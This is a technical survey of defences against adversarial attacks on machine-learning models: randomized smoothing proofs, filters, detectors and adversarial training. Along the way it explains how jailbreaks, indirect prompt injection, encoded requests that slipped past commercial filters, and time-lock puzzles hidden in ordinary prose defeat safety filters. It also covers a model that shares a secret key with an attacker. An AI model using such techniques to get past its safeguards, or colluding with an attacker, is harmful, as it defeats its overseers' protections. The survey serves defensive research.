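# Four Defences for Machine-Learning Models Compared: Input Modification, Randomized Smoothing, AI Supervision and Adversarial Training

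## The attacks, the four defences and how they are judged

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples (its weights) instead of from rules a programmer wrote. This lets it do things nobody can write rules for, such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph. It also means the model can respond to things its makers did not intend, and an attacker searches for inputs where it does.

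An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first such attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Attackers later targeted language models with jailbreaks and prompt injections, which work through words. Four families of defence are in common use against all of these attacks: input modification, randomized smoothing, AI supervision and adversarial training. Data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from, and model theft, which copies a model through its answers, need other defences.

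### Why many tiny changes add up

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and computes a score for each possible label. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest classifier, a linear one, computes each score by multiplying every value by a weight and adding the results.

Suppose that a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat", and that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the scale. One such change moves the score by roughly 0.0003, which is nothing. But the attacker picks the direction of every change, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that all of them push the same way:

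3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A dog image that scored 0.5 can now score −0.46, which makes it a cat. Random noise of the same strength doesn't have this effect because its changes mostly cancel out. It typically shifts the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attack does. A model can therefore work well on grainy photos and still fail against an attacker.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score can shift by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *ε* is the largest change to any input value, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of input values. The shift therefore grows with the number of values, even if the change to each one stays the same size. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A change of 0.25 per value, which is large but leaves the digits legible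 to people, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Researchers disagree about how far this explanation applies to deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the same sum to explain their failures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found evidence against it. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The sum is best taken as an illustration of how small changes accumulate, though the attack derived from it works regardless.

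For a deep network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error would rise if each input value rose a little. The one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full *ε* in whichever direction raises the error. Since the gradient is only accurate close to where the attacker computed it, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent repeats the step on a smaller scale:

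1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every value a small distance in the direction that raises the error.
3. If any value has strayed further than *ε* from the original, put it back at the limit (this is the "projection").
4. Repeat from the new image.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The results support this conjecture but don't prove it. The method nevertheless became the standard test.

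Plain projected gradient descent still works against commercial systems. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran it on freely available image models and sent the results to production systems whose internals they could not see. They took eight photographs of well-documented historical events and altered each, within a limit of 8/255, to match the words "fake news" more closely. When asked whether the events were real, Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in all of them. In a companion test, which tried to make models mistake one celebrity for another chosen by the attacker, success fell almost to zero when the limit was lowered to 4/255.

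### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, because a claim of security without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

For images, the main limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm measures the overall size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack in the worked example has an L-infinity size of 8/255 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Real attackers have no such limits. Someone writing malware, for example, can change as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend the artificial limit because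 a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against realistic attacks.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be detailed scores or only the final answer. In a transfer attack, like the one on the historical photographs, the attacker starts from a stand-in model and hopes the target has the same weaknesses. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) consider transfer the most realistic threat of the three, because companies guard their weights and can limit queries. Researchers still prefer white-box tests, because a defence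 that truly withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands the others.

Attackers have different goals with language models. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to start again for each one. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when it reads the text for the user. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

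Successful attacks on image classifiers are easy to count, because a program can check that the change to a picture of a dog is within budget and that the model answered "cat". *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why text is much harder. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and even people struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Early studies searched answers for set phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judges. A defence that contains a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful text. Text attacks also have no natural budget, since any text is allowed. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a researcher can check whether an unauthorized email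 was sent, but building a realistic office for the model to work in takes a lot of effort.

### Where the four defences act

Input modification changes or screens inputs before they reach the model. A program may compress or clean an image to remove the attacker's changes, mark which parts of a prompt come from an untrusted source, or reject inputs that look manipulated.

Randomized smoothing changes how the system makes a prediction. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. This answer comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size could have altered it.

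AI supervision uses a separate system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. This system can be a second model or a small detector (a "probe") that reads the first model's internal activity. A trained classifier that screens prompts could reasonably count as either AI supervision or input modification.

Adversarial training builds resistance into the model's weights. Developers generate attacks against the model during training and teach it to respond to them correctly, so nothing extra has to run after training.

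### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack existed before the defence and does not change in response to it. Usually, this means testing against a published list of old jailbreaks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is created after the defenders have fully specified their defence and that exploits knowledge of it. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

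The choice between a standard and an adaptive attack can reverse a result. Some defences scramble the gradients that projected gradient descent follows, so the standard attack fails. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradients another way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests. Those defences protected an earlier generation of image classifiers, but the pattern has carried over to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt to stop injections. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

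Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the defence, because designs leak. Under this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, a system should stay safe when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's answers. Fresh random noise for every input meets this requirement, but a hidden filter does not. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

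However, there is some evidence that concealing whether a defence exists can help. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks against 181 image models and found that attackers did better when their stand-in and the target were either both defended or both undefended. On small images, choosing the wrong kind of stand-in reduced the damage by about 49 percentage points on average against an undefended target, and by about 5 against a defended one. Still, it seems unwise to rely on concealment where an attacker can try both kinds of stand-in and see which works.

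### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its aim. The two can differ greatly. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fifty attempts on one target has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that control robots, defines a related figure, the bypass rate, as the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never steps in. A bypass does not always lead to harm, because the model behind the guard may still refuse.

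A defence can also make a model less useful to honest users, by lowering its ordinary accuracy or causing false refusals. Ordinary accuracy is how often the model is right on inputs that nobody has tampered with or, for a language model, how well it does normal work. False refusals are harmless requests that the system blocks or declines. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a rule-based defence against jailbreaks, evaluates safety and usefulness together. Its safety results also look different depending on the measure. Across 33 models, the defence raised the share of malicious prompts that ended in refusal from 6.1% to 50.1%, but 26.9% of answers still fell in the most harmful band, down from 49.8%.

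Training overhead is the computing a defence needs once, before use. Running overhead is the extra computing and delay it adds to every request. The robot study measures delay as the time an episode takes with the guard divided by the time without it. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) points out that delay measurements can mislead because automated attacks stop as soon as they succeed, which can make a weak defence look fast. It therefore times only the attacks that the defence stopped. This removes the bias but leaves out harmless requests, where ordinary users would notice the delay.

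Engineering effort is the staff time needed to build a defence, tune it and keep it current, and it has no agreed unit. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which helps developers choose combinations of defences, weighs security, usefulness and efficiency. A company with two engineers might well put engineering effort ahead of all three.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet, but guarantees nothing outside them. Proofs can also show that some kinds of defence must fail. Security proofs are scarce, however. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers rely on, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

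Experiments fill much of the gap, but unevenly. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security, but a failed attack doesn't rule out others that would succeed. Random testing provides even weaker evidence of security. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce earlier results.

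Observing deployed systems shows how defences perform against attackers with real motives and how much they inconvenience real users. However, operators can count only the attacks they catch, so they cannot calculate what share they miss. Surveys and interviews record which defences practitioners use, what they spend on them and why they abandon them. A practitioner's confidence in a defence is weak evidence that it works unless someone has tried hard to break it.

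## What randomized smoothing proves

It is hard to prove that a large neural network is robust, because nobody can map where such a network changes its answer. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by taking a vote among the network's answers to noisy copies of an input, then proving that the winner stays the same if the input changes by less than a certain radius. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii than the votes could justify. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that the votes alone support, and later work builds on its formula.

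The method wraps around an ordinary image classifier, called the base classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every value in each copy. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of this noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. Classify every copy and count the votes for each label.
3. From the count, work out a lower bound on *p*, the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label.
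4. If the bound is above one half, return the winning label with a certified radius of *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and no change with an L2 size below 0.64 can alter the majority answer. A 99% vote would give a radius of 1.16, and a 60% vote only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

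The operator sees only the picture that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The guarantee still helps. If every picture within 0.64 of the received one gets the same answer, then the original does too, provided the attacker changed the picture by less than 0.64.

A certified answer can still be wrong, because the base classifier may consistently mislabel the noisy copies. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

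### Why the proof works

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the picture, and a fraction *p* of the cloud lies in the region that the base classifier labels "dog". When an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud shifts. How small the "dog" fraction could become depends on the shape of the region, which is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible shape.

The shift makes points behind the original picture rarer and points ahead of it more common. The worst classifier therefore uses up its "dog" region on the points furthest behind and gives a different label to everything ahead. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.)

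A flat boundary reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations ahead of the original picture, and a change of L2 size *s* moves the cloud *s*/σ standard deviations towards it. The fraction still labelled "dog" is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/σ)

This stays above one half as long as *s* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), which is the certified radius. In the example above, a change of size 0.3 leaves "dog" with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of size 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

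The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design. When Cohen and colleagues published it, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that for any larger change, some base classifier would have produced the same votes on the original input but a different majority answer on the changed one. Proving a larger radius would therefore require information about the classifier besides its votes.

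Smoothing does not make every classifier safer. For a linear classifier with two labels, the smoothed version gives the same answers as the original, and the certified radius is the input's distance to the decision boundary. For example, if the linear dog-and-cat classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 gives a dog picture a score of 0.5, the picture's certified radius is 0.90 at any noise level, provided *p* is known exactly. The attack that changed every value by 8/255 had an L2 size of 1.74, which is larger than this radius, so its success does not contradict the proof.

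### The price of sampling

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used a standard confidence bound and accepted a 0.1% chance that it would be too high. If 900 out of 1,000 copies agree, the bound on *p* is about 0.867 and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.56. If 90,000 out of 100,000 agree, the radius is 0.63.

Sampling also caps the radius, even when every copy agrees. After *n* unanimous votes at the same error level, the bound on *p* is 0.001^(1/*n*). This limits the radius to about 2.46σ for 1,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000, so using a hundred times as much computing increases the maximum radius by only about 55%. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million unanimous votes.

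With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten categories, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures at that speed would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Small devices are much slower. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 691 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 picture on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a compact network.

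Giving an answer without a radius takes far less computation. With 100 copies, the ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues answered in 0.15 seconds and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 1,000 copies it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%.

An attacker can often make the system abstain with a change smaller than the certified radius. Such a change cannot produce a wrong majority, but it can bring the vote close to a tie. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. In the example, the winner is sure to keep 60% of the vote only up to a radius of 0.51. A system that refers abstentions to a person could probably tolerate this attack, but a self-driving car might not.

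### More noise, less accuracy

The radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the first smoothed models on untouched pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The σ = 0.25 model certified more pictures at a radius of 0.5 than the other two did, at 49%. It certified none at a radius of 1.0, because its radius was capped at 3.81σ, or 0.95. Certifying a radius of 2.0 required σ = 1, and that model did so for only 19% of pictures.

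The base classifier also needs training on noisy pictures. The proof holds without it, but the votes are then useless. Lin and colleagues smoothed a network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, and it got 8.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, slightly worse than guessing. The same kind of network trained with noise got 63.4%. Adding smoothing to an existing model may therefore mean retraining it with noise.

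### Certified accuracy since 2019

The first large improvement combined smoothing with adversarial training. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, searches for input changes that make the smoothed classifier's vote wrong and trains the base classifier to label the changed inputs correctly. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22% to 38%.

Three years later, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for special training by putting a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, which is what smoothing adds. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier. Other defences also use diffusion models to clean inputs, but without a certificate. The 2022 method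 certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, against 57% for the best earlier method, and classified 82.8% of unattacked pictures correctly at the same noise level.

The researchers ran the denoiser only once on each copy. Image generators run it hundreds of times, but when the noise is heavy, this adds details, and the classifier may then recognize something that was never in the picture. Even a single pass adds such details at high noise levels, and the researchers attribute their weaker results at large radii to this. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 13.1%, while SmoothAdv had certified 20%.

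Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that weakness in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for noise that would leave the denoised picture as confusing as possible, then trained the classifier on those pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures each method certified at each radius, using the method's best noise level for that radius.

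| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.5 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 29 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 67.4 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 56 | 37 | 20 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 56 | 29 |

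The rows are not a controlled comparison. Carlini and colleagues used classifiers trained on extra data, and their CIFAR-10 row includes some fine-tuning on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, which probably explains their lower figures at small radii. They also tested only 100 ImageNet pictures. When they fine-tuned a classifier on ordinary denoised pictures, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed, it certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.0. Their own method certified six and seven more pictures, respectively. The gains at larger radii are more credible because they appear on both datasets, but the exact ImageNet numbers are not very reliable.

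Denoising requires extra computation. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, they cut the number of copies to 10,000 and used a much larger denoiser.

### Faster certificates, weaker guarantees

To save time, a method can stop sampling once the votes are clear enough, using statistics that remain valid whenever sampling stops. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method of this kind cut the time per picture from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy. Two methods from 2026 are faster still, but they prove less.

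Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote after processing the picture once. They measure its errors on a separate set of pictures and subtract a safety margin from its predictions. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method has saved as much computation as the training used.

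The guarantee holds only on average over pictures from the same source as those used to set the margin, which excludes pictures altered by an attacker. The proof shows that the *smoothed* classifier's answer is stable around an ordinary picture, but the deployed system uses the surrogate's answer. The surrogate is a normal neural network, and the proof does not rule out an attacker finding an altered picture to which it gives a wrong label and a large radius. The method seems better suited to measuring robustness on trusted data than to defending a system under attack.

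Lin and colleagues treat the network as linear near the picture and calculate how noise would spread through this simplified version. Sampling from the result takes very little compute and replaces the noisy copies. They report 75.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, in 0.7 seconds per picture, with a network that had no noise training. This would be almost twice the figure for SmoothAdv.

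However, the paper's own comparison casts doubt on the 75.2% figure. When the same kind of network was sampled directly at the same noise level, it certified no pictures at that radius and got only 8.4% right at any radius. The two results cannot both be true of the same vote. The likely cause is the linear approximation. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an L2 distance of about 28, far beyond the region where a network is close to linear, and the paper's error analysis covers only a later step of the calculation. The 75.2% is therefore an estimate from an approximation and shouldn't be ranked alongside the sampled certificates.

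### Small changes to every pixel

A certificate for L2 changes gives no useful guarantee against a rotated picture or a large sticker on a road sign. Its guarantee is also weak against the usual test attacks, which have an L-infinity limit such as 8/255.

A change of at most *ε* to each of *d* values has an L2 size of at most *ε*√*d*, so an L2 radius of *R* covers all L-infinity changes up to *R*/√*d*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An L2 radius of 1 therefore covers every change of up to only 1/388 per value, or about 0.66/255. Even the radius of 3.0, at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of their pictures, covers less than 2/255 per value.

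Covering 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, that radius requires σ of about 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a radius of 1.74 is enough.

The conversion isn't wasteful, either. Because the L2 result is tight, Gaussian noise and vote counts cannot certify any L-infinity change larger than *R*/√*d*.

Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by proving that doubling the width and height of a picture allows twice the noise and twice the L2 radius. Larger pictures tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the eye or the network can average over them. This result addresses the worry that L2 certificates become less meaningful for large pictures. For L-infinity changes, the guarantee per value only stays the same instead of shrinking, because √*d* doubles too.

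### Whether other kinds of noise escape the limit

Cohen and colleagues suspected that different kinds of noise would suit different kinds of change, and in some cases they do. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that does not need Gaussian noise and applies it to attacks that corrupt training labels. Uniform noise works well for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Lin and colleagues list a 2020 method that certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an L1 radius of 1.0.

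L-infinity is different because many small changes add up while random noise cancels out, which is also why the attacks work. Suppose the attacker moves each value up or down by *ε* in some pattern, and a base classifier has the original picture and the pattern built in. The classifier takes each value's difference from the original, reverses the sign wherever the pattern goes down, and averages the results. The attack raises this average by exactly *ε*.

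The noise moves the average too, but by much less. If σ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the noise per value, then for at least one pattern the noise moves the average by a typical amount of at most σ/√*d*. This holds for any noise distribution, even if the noise is correlated between pixels. Unless σ is at least comparable to *ε*√*d*, the imagined classifier can tell noisy originals from noisy attacked copies almost every time and give them different labels. The votes on the original picture can't show whether the real base classifier behaves like this, so a certificate based on them can't rule it out.

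Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, gives a minimum for the noise required. To certify a change of 8/255 from a 90% vote, noise of any shape needs σ of at least 1.9 on a 224-by-224 picture, compared with 0.27 on a 32-by-32 one. Gaussian noise needs several times more. At σ = 1.9, the typical disturbance to a pixel is nearly twice the range from black to white, and little of the picture would survive. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify L-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, a 2020 paper by Blum, Dick and colleagues, raises this concern.

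Some newer methods add more noise to some values than to others. Lin and colleagues list one from 2025, called UCAN, at 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on ImageNet for an L2 radius of 1.0. The CIFAR-10 figure would be the highest sampled figure at that radius by a wide margin. But uneven Gaussian noise naturally certifies an ellipsoid, which is wide where the noise is strong and narrow where it is weak, so a single radius may not mean the same thing as it does for a ball. The L-infinity argument also still applies, since it depends only on the average strength of the noise.

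The argument assumes that the noise distribution is the same for every picture, so methods that adapt to each input are harder to rule out. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adjusts the denoising as it proceeds, but its ImageNet experiments concern L2 robustness, so they offer no evidence that adapting avoids the argument's conclusion. A more promising approach is probably to use information about the base classifier beyond its votes, although the proof would then no longer work for every network.

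### A certificate for network traffic

The dimension problem matters much less when the attacker controls only a few numbers. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, trained two language models with eight billion parameters each to classify network connections as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. Each connection is a list of 25 to 83 features, such as packet sizes, port numbers and timings, which a program turns into text for the model. An attacker can directly set between 14 and 27 of them. Li adds Gaussian noise only to those, before the conversion to text, so the original proof still applies. (SmoothLLM, which alters the characters of a prompt, needs a different argument.)

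With so few features, an L2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26 covers any change of up to 0.05 per feature, on a normalized scale. Li certified between 55% and 100% of connections at that level on two datasets. On a third, Li certified about 3% with the standard training recipe. Doubling the number of noisy training examples raised this to about 65%, which again shows that certification depends heavily on a base classifier that copes with noise. The test sets were small, at 120 to 168 connections, and almost all had equal numbers from each class, unlike traffic on a real network.

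The number of samples limited the certified radius more than the dimension did. Each vote requires a run of a language model, so Li used only 200 noisy copies, which caps the radius at 0.46 when σ is 0.25. The next attack budget in the study, 0.15 per feature, requires a radius of at least 0.56, so no connection could have received a certificate for it at that noise level, even if all 200 votes agreed.

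Restricting the noise to the features an attacker can set directly also helped less than it appears to in the main comparison. On one dataset, Li's method certified 76% of connections at a radius of 0.05, against 4% when noise was added to every feature, but the model in that baseline had been trained for the restricted noise. After training with noise in every feature, the baseline certified 57% on this dataset, and on another it beat Li's method by 99% to 82%. The restriction still makes the guarantee match what an attacker can directly change, which is a good reason to use it even where it doesn't certify more connections.

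The certificate assumes that all other features stay fixed, but some of them, such as overall flow rates, depend partly on the attacker's behaviour over time. An attacker who sends more packets may change both the packet count and the flow rate, and the certificate does not cover that combination.

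## What theory rules out for filters, detectors and training

Randomized smoothing comes with a guarantee, although it is weak for changes spread over every pixel of a large picture. The best-known theorems about the other three defences show that, under certain assumptions, a filter, a detector or a training method must fail or give something up. How much these results matter depends on how closely real systems match the assumptions.

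### Filters much weaker than the model

Companies usually screen prompts with a filter far smaller than the model behind it, because a large filter would add cost and delay to every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can exploit this difference. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a cheap way to write harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. (The filter has to let innocent prompts through.)

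The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard one, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder on division by *n* after each step, where *n* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Nobody knows a shortcut without the primes, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its much smaller remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

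For example, if *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The solver has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 at once. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and as many squarings as the maker likes.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. A filter without time for the squarings can't read the request, but it could still block anything that looks encrypted. Ball and colleagues therefore hide the puzzle in ordinary prose. A language model normally uses random numbers to help choose each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, processed to look random, and the model produces a normal-looking prompt. The guarded model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the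 puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that recognized such prompts could also distinguish the puzzle from random numbers, and under the assumption no filter that fast can do so.

The theorem's obvious weakness is that its proof relies on a model built for the purpose, and the 2025 paper says that this model's behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows only that no such prompt filter works for every model, not that one must fail for any particular commercial model. This result matters most to someone who has to filter a model without seeing inside it, such as a regulator. The theorem also assumes that the model can run for far more steps than the filter. According to the revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the usual comparison is between a model that runs for *t* steps and a filter limited to *t* raised to some power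 below one. If that power were one half, a model running for a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to a million. The theorem does not clearly cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

Still, a much cruder version of the idea has worked in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an attack that put requests into a simple code. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through, and the models decoded them and gave forbidden answers. The attack succeeded because the filters could not decode everything the models could. Ball and colleagues describe the same attack as a failure of the models' safety training, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the filters.

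Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs about as much computing as the model itself, plus access to its internals, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The claim about spending goes well beyond the theorem, which compares only the running times of a filter and a model. The theorem also does not rule out defences that act after the model has decoded the request. A probe on the model's internal activity might detect the request at that point, or the model might refuse because of its training.

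Two companion theorems cover other filters. One shows that an output filter can fail even if it is more powerful than the model, but only where judging the harm takes far more computing than the filter has. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognize. Their hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The other theorem applies to filters that rewrite prompts, but only when the edits are too light to destroy the hidden message, so a thorough paraphrase might still work.

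The 2025 paper also considers a model that shares a secret key with the attacker. In that case, no filter that runs in a feasible time can catch the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. This result applies only if the model actively helps the attacker, so it mainly matters to people supervising a model they don't trust.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

A defender who can't label altered pictures correctly might hope at least to spot and reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that this is hardly any easier. Suppose a detector labels an ordinary picture correctly and, for every altered version within a distance *ε*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The following procedure then classifies correctly every version within *ε*/2, without rejecting any:

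1. Run the detector on the picture, and return its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search all pictures within *ε*/2 of this one for any that the detector accepts, and return that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within *ε*/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most *ε*/2 from the altered picture, and so at most *ε* from the original. The detector never accepts a picture in that range with a wrong label, so the answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

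The search would take far too long to be practical, but Tramèr offers the result as a plausibility check on claims about detectors. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and data seems to limit robust classification more than computing power does. A claim to detect attacks of size *ε* should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size *ε*/2.

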